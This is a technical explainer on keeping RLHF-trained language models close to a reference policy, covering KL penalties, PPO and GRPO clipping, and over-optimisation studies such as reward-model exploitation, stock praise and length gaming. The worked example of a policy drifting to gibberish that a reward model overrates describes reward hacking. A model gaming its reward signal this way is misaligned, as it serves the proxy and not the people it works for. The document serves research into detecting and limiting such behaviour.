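# Keeping a language model close to its reference policy during RLHF: KL penalties and clipping

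## Background: the reward, the reference policy and the old policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses, a separate network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce responses that this network scores highly. The model already writes well before this last stage, which can damage that ability because the score only approximates what people want. Most implementations therefore keep a frozen copy of the model and penalise the trained one for moving away from it. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the movement. However, Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many projects that train models to reason on checkable answers have switched the penalty off.

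A second method, clipping, limits how much the model changes while it trains on one batch of its own text. Clipping and the KL penalty compare the model with different earlier versions of itself.

### From language model to policy

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these:

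π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. A language model is a policy in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. One can also treat the whole response as a single action, which is often simpler because the reward is usually given only once, for the finished text.

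Developers normally put a model through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They collect example responses and train the model to give each token in them a higher probability. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and some basic skills, but not which of two passable answers is better or what to avoid. The amounts of data can be modest. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe others copied, used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

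The reward model is trained on human comparisons to give each response a score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labellers four continuations of a text, asked them to pick the best, and trained a network whose scores predict the choice. With only two responses, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. A 1-point lead gives a probability of 73%, and a 2-point lead gives 88%. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the initial model. The scale affects how much a penalty measured in nats counts against a reward measured in points.

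These scores are only moderately reliable. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of choices for sentiment and 46% for summaries. For mathematics or code, a program can often replace the reward model, returning 1 if the answer matches or the tests pass and 0 if not. Such a verifiable reward avoids the need to estimate preferences, but it works only for tasks that a program can check.

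### The training loop

The reinforcement-learning stage repeats one cycle. The model samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the response (or a token in it) did than expected. A gradient step makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm commonly takes one to four such steps on a batch before the model samples a new one. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the model wrote 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, with four gradient steps per batch, for a total of roughly 1,950 batches and 7,800 steps.

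Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates advantages with a value model, an additional language model that predicts the remaining reward at each token. A token has a positive advantage when the outcome is better than predicted. From the second gradient step on a batch onward, the text comes from a slightly out-of-date version of the model. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. It clips this ratio so that pushing it beyond a set margin from 1 does not improve the objective. In RLHF, PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token.

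Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value model, which saves memory. It samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses score 1 and two score 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If all four score the same, the advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped weight, but its standard form adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward.

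### Three policies, two of them called "reference"

Both algorithms, in their usual RLHF form, involve three versions of the language model.

| Policy | Symbol | What it is for | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | π_θ | The model in training, and the eventual product | At every gradient step |
| Old policy | π_old | Generates the present batch; clipping compares the current policy with it | At every new batch, when the current policy replaces it |
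| Reference policy | π_ref | Fixed point for the KL penalty | In most runs, never |

In the run described above, the current policy changed about 7,800 times and the old policy about 1,950 times, while the reference policy stayed fixed. The reference policy is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. All three policies are identical at the first gradient step of such a run, which may be one reason people confuse them.

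Some texts call the old policy "the reference", reasonably enough, because PPO measures its update against it. Lambert does this in places, but warns beside his PPO code that he means the policy at the time of sampling, which is not necessarily the reference policy in the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, a survey by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), avoids the ambiguity by using the term "behaviour policy" for the old policy. When a paper or a piece of code is unclear, readers can check where the probabilities come from. If they date from when the model generated the batch, they belong to the old policy, whatever the variable is called. Here "reference" always means the fixed model used in the KL penalty.

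### KL divergence and the two ratios

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

with the sum running over all outcomes y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Exchanging P and Q generally changes it, so it is not a true distance, although, as Lambert, in *Regularization*, remarks, people in the field say "KL distance" anyway.

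The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence affects what the penalty discourages. Reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), averages over text from the current policy and becomes large when that policy often produces text the reference would almost never produce. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), averages over text from the reference and becomes large when the current policy has nearly stopped producing text that is common under the reference. RLHF mostly uses reverse KL, which suits the training loop because the loop already samples from the current policy and needs the reference only to compute probabilities for the same text.

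Since a response's probability is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and so is the log-ratio between two policies:

log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ_t log [π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. One consequence is that small differences add up over a long response. If the average log-ratio is 0.01 nats per token, a response of 500 tokens accumulates 5 nats, which makes it about 150 times as probable under the current policy as under the reference. A KL figure therefore means little until one knows whether it is per token or per response.

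The ratio inside these logarithms is the **reference ratio**, π_θ / π_ref, for a token or for a whole response. Clipping in PPO and GRPO uses the **update ratio**, π_θ / π_old, for a token that the old policy sampled. The update ratio returns to 1 at the start of each new batch, because the old policy is then set to the current one. The reference ratio is not reset with each batch, so it reflects all the movement since the reference was frozen.

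### A prompt with three responses

The following invented example illustrates these quantities, and the calculations in later sections use it too. One prompt has exactly three possible responses. Response A is good, B is fluent but dull, and C is gibberish to which the reward model happens to give a high score. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001, and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 3.

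By the formula for two-way choices, the scores imply that a person would pick the gibberish over the good answer 88% of the time. An error this large is plausible for a response that turns up once in a thousand samples, since human comparisons of the reference policy's text would hardly ever include it.

Suppose that training has moved the current policy to 0.600, 0.300 and 0.100.

| Response | Score | Reference probability | Current probability | Reference ratio | Log-ratio | Current probability × log-ratio |
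|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B (dull) | 0 | 0.399 | 0.300 | 0.75 | −0.285 | −0.086 |
| C (gibberish) | 3 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 100 | 4.605 | 0.461 |

The reverse KL is the sum of the last column, 0 − 0.086 + 0.461 = 0.375 nats. The average reward model score has risen from 0.603 to 0.900. All of that gain comes from C, the gibberish response, which now makes up one response in ten. The good answer is exactly as likely as before.

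C's contribution also exceeds the total reverse KL, because B's contribution is negative. Individual log-ratios can be negative even though their average under the current policy cannot. The forward KL for the same two policies is only 0.109 nats, because it weights C by the reference's probability of 0.001, so C has little effect on it. The reverse KL is therefore more sensitive to rare text that has become common.

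The per-token log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the whole response. Suppose A and C share their first token and differ at the second. The first token has probability 0.601 under the reference policy and 0.700 under the current policy, a log-ratio of 0.152. The second token of C, where the text goes wrong, has probability 0.00166 under the reference policy and 0.143 under the current policy, a log-ratio of 4.453. The two log-ratios sum to 4.605, the figure in the table, and almost all of that comes from the second token.

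The two ratios can be very different at that same token. If the old policy gave it a probability of 0.125 when it generated the batch, the update ratio is 0.143 / 0.125, or about 1.14, which looks like a small step, while the reference ratio is about 86.

### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than RLHF. In KL control, a branch of control theory, an agent maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to recurrent networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on existing melodies, kept a fixed copy as the prior policy, and trained another copy with reinforcement learning to follow rules of music theory. A second experiment applied the method to strings that encode molecules. Earlier projects had used supervised training mainly to give reinforcement learning a good start,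 and reinforcement learning then overwrote what the network had learned from data. Jaques and colleagues thought this unwise when the reward was hand-made and incomplete.

Their objective was the average reward divided by a constant c, minus the reverse KL to the fixed copy. Multiplying through by c gives the reward minus c times the KL, so c is equivalent to the coefficient now usually written β. For each token, the penalty adds log π_ref − log π_θ to the objective. The first term favours tokens that were likely in the original data. The second favours randomness in the choice of token, and without it the best policy under their objective would always pick the highest-valued token. Besides measuring the reward, they found that people rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than those of the original network, and that a higher share of the generated molecules was valid.

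Jaques and colleagues kept the prior fixed, whereas Ψ-learning, one of the methods they built on, used the policy from the previous iteration as its prior. Penalizing divergence from the previous policy makes each step conservative but doesn't keep the model close to any particular starting point, so it is more like clipping than the modern KL penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues credited this work when they applied the penalty to learning from human preferences. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with PPO, subtracting β times the response's reference log-ratio from the reward model's score. With 5,000 human comparisons per task, labellers preferred the tuned model's text to the untuned model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. The labellers judged only style, so these percentages do not measure fluency separately. The researchers wrote that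 the penalty kept the output varied and held the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores could be valid. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because they relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

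## Measuring reward, drift and fluency, and what happens without a constraint

How well a KL penalty appears to work depends on what one measures. Limiting drift from the reference policy may protect at least four things, and a training run can lose one of them while keeping the others.

Fluency is how well written a text is, whatever its content. The reward model's range of validity is the range of text on which its scores still follow human preference. Outside that range, the scores are extrapolations, and training may find text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this risk as the reason for the penalty. Diversity is how much responses vary, both across prompts and among several samples for one prompt. Earlier abilities are skills, such as arithmetic or translation, that the reward does not test, so training may damage them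 without anyone noticing.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a summarisation model with a KL penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, to keep its outputs diverse and within the range where the reward model is valid.

### What to log

No single number covers all four, so a run needs several.

| Quantity | How to obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | Average over new responses to held-out prompts | Text that the reward model misjudges |
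| Independent judgement | People, a stronger language model, or a larger "gold" reward model kept out of training | Errors that the judge shares with the reward model |
| KL per response | Sum of the token log-ratios to the reference policy, averaged over responses | Whether the drift helped or harmed |
| Perplexity | Probability of the text under a separate language model | Repetition and irrelevance |
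| Diversity | Share of distinct word pairs; several samples per prompt | Whether the varied text is any good |
| Length | Tokens per response | Whether the extra text is useful |
| General ability | Fixed benchmarks run on saved checkpoints | Skills outside the benchmarks |

The independent judgement costs the most, and it is the only entry that can show directly that the reward model has gone wrong. It works only if training does not optimise it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines a win rate as the share of cases in which the tuned model's response gets a higher reward than the original model's. The methods optimise that same reward, so the win rate is based on the reward-model score and cannot expose its errors.

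Length needs to be measured separately because people tend to prefer longer answers and reward models tend to score them higher, but not always to the same degree. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with minimal edits. When an improving edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training a policy on that reward model therefore encourages longer summaries. Their final 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model. After correcting for length, labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

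### Perplexity and fluency

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a response of T tokens and a scoring model q, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_<t) )

A perplexity of 32 means the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. Garbled text usually has a high perplexity, so researchers use perplexity as a stand-in for fluency.

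Perplexity is a poor stand-in for fluency when text is repetitive. Suppose a 100-token response repeats one ten-token sentence ten times. The scoring model might give each token of the first sentence a probability of 0.03, and each later token, now easy to predict, a probability of 0.9. The response's perplexity is then about 1.6, far lower than that of ordinary prose. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues note that beam search, a decoding method that looks for high-probability text, can lead to repetition.

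The three-response example from the previous section shows the same problem with diversity. If we treat each response as a single token and score it with the reference policy, the reference's own output has a perplexity of 1.97. Output from the policy that produces gibberish 10% of the time has a perplexity of 3.57, so perplexity does detect the gibberish. But a policy that gives answer A every time gets 1.67, which is better than the reference's own score, even though the policy has lost all variety.

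The example also shows why the scoring model should be separate from the reference policy. The average negative log-probability of a response under the reference policy equals the reverse KL plus the current policy's entropy (its average negative log-probability under itself). For the policy with 10% gibberish, this is 0.375 + 0.898 = 1.273 nats, and exp(1.273) is the perplexity of 3.57 above. Perplexity under the reference is therefore redundant if KL and entropy are already logged.

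Perplexity can also stop tracking what people like as a model improves. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether the log-probability of a summary under their supervised models predicted which of two summaries labellers would prefer. For pairs written by the models trained on human feedback, log-probability matched the labellers' preference at most 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models matched it 62% of the time. It is safer to ask people about fluency directly, separately from accuracy or tone. For their final models, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate coherence, meaning how easy a summary is to read on its own, separately from its coverage and accuracy.

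### Drawing a reward–KL frontier

Almost any method can get more reward by moving the policy further from the reference policy. If method X scores higher than method Y, it may be better, or it may only have been trained for longer or with a weaker penalty. Researchers therefore usually plot reward against KL per response and compare the methods at the same KL.

The points can come from successive checkpoints of a single run, since KL normally grows as training continues, or from a set of runs with different coefficients. Mudgal and colleagues vary the penalty strength for PPO and for two methods that train on preference pairs. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, they vary n. The KL of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. They focus on KL values below 10 nats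 because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting beyond that. One method dominates another if it gets more reward at the same KL.

We can compute the frontier exactly for the three-response example. Under the best policy for a coefficient β, each response's probability is its reference probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose an independent judge gives A and B the same scores as the reward model (1 and 0) but gives the gibberish C −2 instead of 3.

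| β | Share of A | Share of C | KL (nats) | Reward-model score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| 1 | 0.796 | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.825 | 0.776 |
| 0.67 | 0.846 | 0.028 | 0.240 | 0.931 | 0.789 |
| 0.5 | 0.847 | 0.077 | 0.500 | 1.078 | 0.693 |
| 0.33 | 0.586 | 0.394 | 2.284 | 1.769 | −0.202 |

The reward-model score rises all the way down the table, but the judge's score peaks near 0.2 nats and then falls, a small example of reward over-optimisation. The policy from the previous section, with a KL of 0.375 and a reward-model score of 0.900, lies below this frontier because the policy for β = 0.67 scores higher at a smaller KL. The judge's score is also higher for the β = 0.67 policy, at 0.789 compared with 0.400.

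*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives two reasons for caution when reading real frontiers. First, two methods at the same KL may have optimised the reward model by different amounts. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach a given score. A policy can also drift in ways that do not affect the reward, which adds KL without changing either score. A comparison at equal KL therefore shows which method gets a higher score from a given amount of drift, but not which one optimised the reward model more. Second, a method can improve the frontier for the reward-model score without changing the frontier for the independent score, as the KL penalty did in those experiments. The vertical axis should therefore show the independent score, and if fluency matters, a second plot should show fluency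 against the same KL.

### Removing the penalty: movie reviews

Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, measured reward, perplexity and diversity as they weakened the KL penalty and then removed it. They gave GPT-2 (117 million parameters) the opening of a movie review, up to 64 tokens long, and trained it with PPO to write a positive 48-token continuation. The reward was the output of a sentiment classifier. In the runs with a penalty, an automatic controller adjusted the penalty coefficient to hold the KL near a target of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1 nats per token, or roughly 1, 2.4 or 4.8 nats per continuation. The results are averages over five random seeds.

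| Target KL per token | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs (share of all pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.297 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| No penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |

With a penalty, the model's sentiment score rose by up to 0.11 and its perplexity rose slightly. The results for targets of 0.05 and 0.1 are too close to distinguish, given the variation between seeds. Without a penalty, sentiment rose by 0.35 over the untuned model, but perplexity rose by almost 10 and the share of distinct word pairs fell by a third. Ramamurthy and colleagues report that the model produced stock praise, such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!", whatever the review was about. NLPO, their variant of PPO, behaved the same way without the penalty, with a sentiment score of 0.858 and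 a perplexity of 41.4.

Human raters also scored 100 continuations per method, with three raters for each. Removing the penalty from PPO lowered the average coherence rating from 3.46 to 3.16 and raised the sentiment rating from 3.58 to 4.36. Untuned GPT-2 scored 3.60 for coherence, and human-written continuations scored 4.13. The raters agreed only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.12 and 0.20 for the two PPO versions. The fall in coherence was still statistically significant (p = 0.035).

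Human raters agreed that the unpenalised text was more positive, so the higher reward reflected a real change in tone. But the text also became less coherent and less varied, which the classifier did not measure. Whether a 0.8-point gain in positive tone justifies a 0.3-point loss of coherence depends on the use.

Another experiment in the same paper shows why diversity should be logged as well as perplexity. When the discount factor, which controls how much of the final reward reaches early tokens, was changed to 1, PPO's perplexity rose to 41.0, nearly the same as without a penalty. But the share of distinct word pairs was 0.295, as high as for the untuned model. Perplexity alone would not distinguish this run from the one that had learned to repeat praise.

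The experiment has limits. The model is tiny by present standards, and the reward is a single classifier. The perplexity scores came from GPT-2, which belongs to the same family as the reference policy. The experiment included no target between 0.1 and unlimited, so it doesn't show at what distance coherence starts to decline.

### Over-optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues studied the effect of optimising a policy more strongly against a reward model that judged overall summary quality, a harder task than classifying sentiment. They used PPO with different KL coefficients to train a range of policies against an early version of their reward model. The policies summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

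Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labellers' preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted and then declined. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

The strongest policy in the series had a KL of about 250 nats. Spread over at most 48 tokens, that is more than 5 nats per token, so a typical token was at least 180 times as probable under this policy as under the supervised model. Few people today would let a run drift that far without noticing, so the far end of the curve demonstrates the failure more than it predicts the results of ordinary training. The labellers gave only an overall preference, so the test shows that quality fell, but not how much of the fall was due to bad writing and how much to fluent text that summarised badly.

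The same problem occurred when optimising ROUGE, an older measure that counts word overlap with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with a learned reward.

### Fitted curves and early stopping

Collecting enough human comparisons to trace such curves in detail is too expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and tracked the gold model's scores. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one experiment.

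Write d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy. They found that the gain in gold score followed

- for best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are fitted constants (the paper writes α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient). Here a sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and b how strongly over-optimisation drags it down. They fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

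For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain equals b·d. With invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.8 and returns to its starting level at 148 nats. The KL at which it returns to that level is always e², or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak. If b falls to 0.3, the peak moves to 106 nats. A modest improvement in the reward model can thus allow much more drift. A KL limit that suits one reward model may therefore be far too tight or too loose for another.

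Larger proxy models had a smaller b. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly learned anything. Policy size mattered less. With the same reward model, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues suggest that two kinds of error are at work. The first is independent, well-behaved noise that the proxy adds to the gold score. This noise makes part of every gain illusory, but if it were the only error, the gold score would still rise. With equal variances for signal and noise, for example, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score. The second kind of error occurs when the policy leaves the range of text on which the proxy was trained, and it is probably why the gold score falls. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers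 are better, which was true of its training data but stops being true as answers keep growing. The range-of-validity argument for limiting drift is based on this second kind of error.

A KL penalty is not necessarily the best way to limit drift. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient in an experiment with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that penalised and unpenalised runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL. The penalty made a run settle at one point on that curve, but stopping an unpenalised run at the same KL would have given the same gold score. At a given KL, the penalised runs had a higher proxy score with no measurable gain in gold score, so the gap between the two scores was wider.

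This is the most direct evidence against the penalty as protection from over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues were less confident in it than in the paper's other findings, and they had signs that it was particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their "unpenalised" runs were also restrained, because PPO limits each step away from the old policy, which slows the drift from the initial one. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. The experiment also compared only gold scores, and two policies with the same KL and gold score may still differ in fluency, variety or how well they keep earlier abilities.

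### Later tests of the curves

These experiments used models from 2019 to 2022, and later work has confirmed some of their results. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the frontier but did not eliminate the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

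*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used newer models to study how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In the paper's theory, the achievable gain in gold reward grows with the square root of either the KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL exceeds that logarithm, the policy has no more information to exploit by drifting further. Because the limit is logarithmic, doubling the data raises the useful KL by only about 0.7 nats, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 6.

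The measured peaks closely followed the predicted dependence on data. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, though a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The study supports the general view that a reward model remains useful only up to a certain amount of optimisation. However, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses sampled from a fixed model and did not train a policy, which they name as a next step. Their results therefore do not show whether a penalty works better than early stopping.

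### Energy loss as a warning sign

Ordinary training has no gold model for locating the peak, and human evaluation is slow. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a signal from inside the policy. Each layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers for every token and puts out another list. They define a layer's energy loss as the sum of the absolute values in its input minus the sum of those in its output, averaged over the tokens of the response. If a token's input is (3, −4, 2) and its output is (1, −2, 1), the energy loss for that token is 9 − 4 = 5.

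In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the energy loss of the final layer grew steadily during PPO training. The researchers had GPT-4 identify responses that exploited the reward model, for example through excessive redundancy or caution, and energy loss increased more for these than for normal responses. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss lowers the upper limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt. Lowering that limit does not necessarily make responses less dependent on their prompts, so the evidence that energy loss indicates reward exploitation is mainly the observed correlation.

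They then used the signal as a constraint in place of a KL penalty. Their method subtracts from the reward a multiple of the difference in energy loss between the trained model and the supervised one on the same prompt. With Llama3-8B on a test of helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred this method's responses to those of PPO with a KL penalty in 59% of cases, preferred PPO's in 11%, and judged the rest ties. On summaries, the figures were 57% and 18%. GPT-4 both identified the exploitative responses and judged most of the comparisons, although the researchers also report checks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with people.

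Anyone who can read the model's internal values can monitor energy loss with little effort. But the definition refers to an "excessive" increase without setting a threshold, and energy loss also rises somewhat in healthy training. A sudden rise is therefore a reason to read samples and run the independent judge early, but by itself it is weak grounds for stopping a run.

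## Setting the KL penalty: target, coefficient and choice of reference

Gao and colleagues found that early stopping protected the gold score as well as a KL penalty did. But a penalty, unlike early stopping, changes the policy that training would reach if it continued indefinitely. That policy has an exact formula, which explains much of the effect of changing the coefficient β or the reference policy.

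### The objective and its optimum

For one prompt x, the penalised objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the response y comes from the policy π, r is the reward, and β is the price of one nat in points of reward. Training maximises the average of J over prompts. To find the best policy for a prompt, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for the reward gives r = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z. Substituting that into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

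J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL in the second term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Lambert's *Lecture 10* calls it the "reward-tilted reference". In the three-response example, the policy that produces 10% gibberish has J = 0.900 − 0.375 = 0.525 at β = 1. The optimum has J = log Z = 0.718, and the difference of 0.193 is the first policy's KL from π*.

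The formula is easier to interpret as odds between two responses:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 at β = 1, by 7.4 at β = 0.5, by 148 at β = 0.2 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A response with zero probability under the reference would still have zero probability, but language models give almost every string some positive probability.

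Real runs can fall well short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model on a known sentiment reward and estimated the reward of π* by reweighting many samples from the reference policy. After 2 million continuations, their trained policies still earned noticeably less reward than the optimum at the same KL, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

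*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets π* as a posterior distribution. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence, and β sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence. Training with the penalty is then a form of variational inference, a search among the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

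With β = 0, the prior drops out and the objective is just the average reward, so the best policy always gives the top-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be a fault even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because nobody wants a language model that can write only one text. They concede that one might want only the best output for translation or summarisation, but argue that even then a full distribution lets users measure the model's uncertainty, and that choosing an answer by comparing several samples often works better than taking the most probable one.

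The reference policy acts as a prior, which is clearer when several answers earn the same reward. Suppose a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. With β = 0, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, including one that repeats a single solution. With a very small positive β, the optimum is almost exactly the reference policy restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference answers correctly 10% of the time, this optimum has a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats (−log 0.1) from the reference. Even a tiny penalty therefore favours keeping the reference's variety among correct answers, although it may be too weak to affect training.

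The Bayesian view also distinguishes between having the wrong target distribution and approximating a good target badly in training. More computation helps only with the second problem. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain the observation that reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL.

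### How the price affects an exploit

The three-response example illustrates a wrong target. The reference policy gives probability 0.600 to A (the good answer), 0.399 to B (the dull answer) and 0.001 to C (the gibberish that the reward model scores at 3).

| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 19.5% | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.825 |
| 0.5 | 84.7% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 0.50 | 1.078 |
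| 0.2 | 2.7% | 0.01% | 97.3% | 6.6 | 2.947 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.9 | 3 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 reduces B's probability by about 12 percentage points. The good answer A gains 5 of them, but C gains nearly 7. At β = 0.2, the policy mostly produces C, which is gibberish. A policy that always produces C has a KL of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so its penalty at this β is 1.4 points. Its score is 2.4 points above the reference policy's average, which leaves it about 1 point ahead after the penalty.

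C overtakes A when β falls below C's lead in score divided by the log of the odds against it under the reference policy, 2 / log 600 = 0.31. Because this threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds, C's rarity protects less than one might expect. If C were a million times rarer under the reference policy, it would still overtake A at β = 0.10. The penalty therefore makes the exploit harder without ruling it out, since C can still win if β is low enough or its score is high enough.

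Forbidding C requires a different target. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The target can set the probability of every cursing response to zero and rescale the rest. Removing C this way gives a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.001 nats. But the developer must be able to recognise C, and if a program could do that, the reward model's error would hardly matter.

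*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses the general case by writing the reward as a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious component. Both parts are divided by the same coefficient, β, in the same exponent, so lowering β strengthens the error along with the true signal. In the example, the independent judge gives C −2, so the reward model's error on C is +5. That error multiplies C's weight by e⁵, or about 148, at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.5.

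### Coefficients in published recipes

Published coefficients vary by a factor of several, and many recent recipes omit the penalty.

| Recipe | Setting |
|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | β = 0.1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | β = 0.03 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, vivid description | β adjusted to reach 6 nats |
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive sentiment | β adjusted to reach 10 nats |
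| open-instruct, an open-source training codebase | β = 0.05 |
| GLM-5, Kimi K2 to K3, TMax | No penalty |

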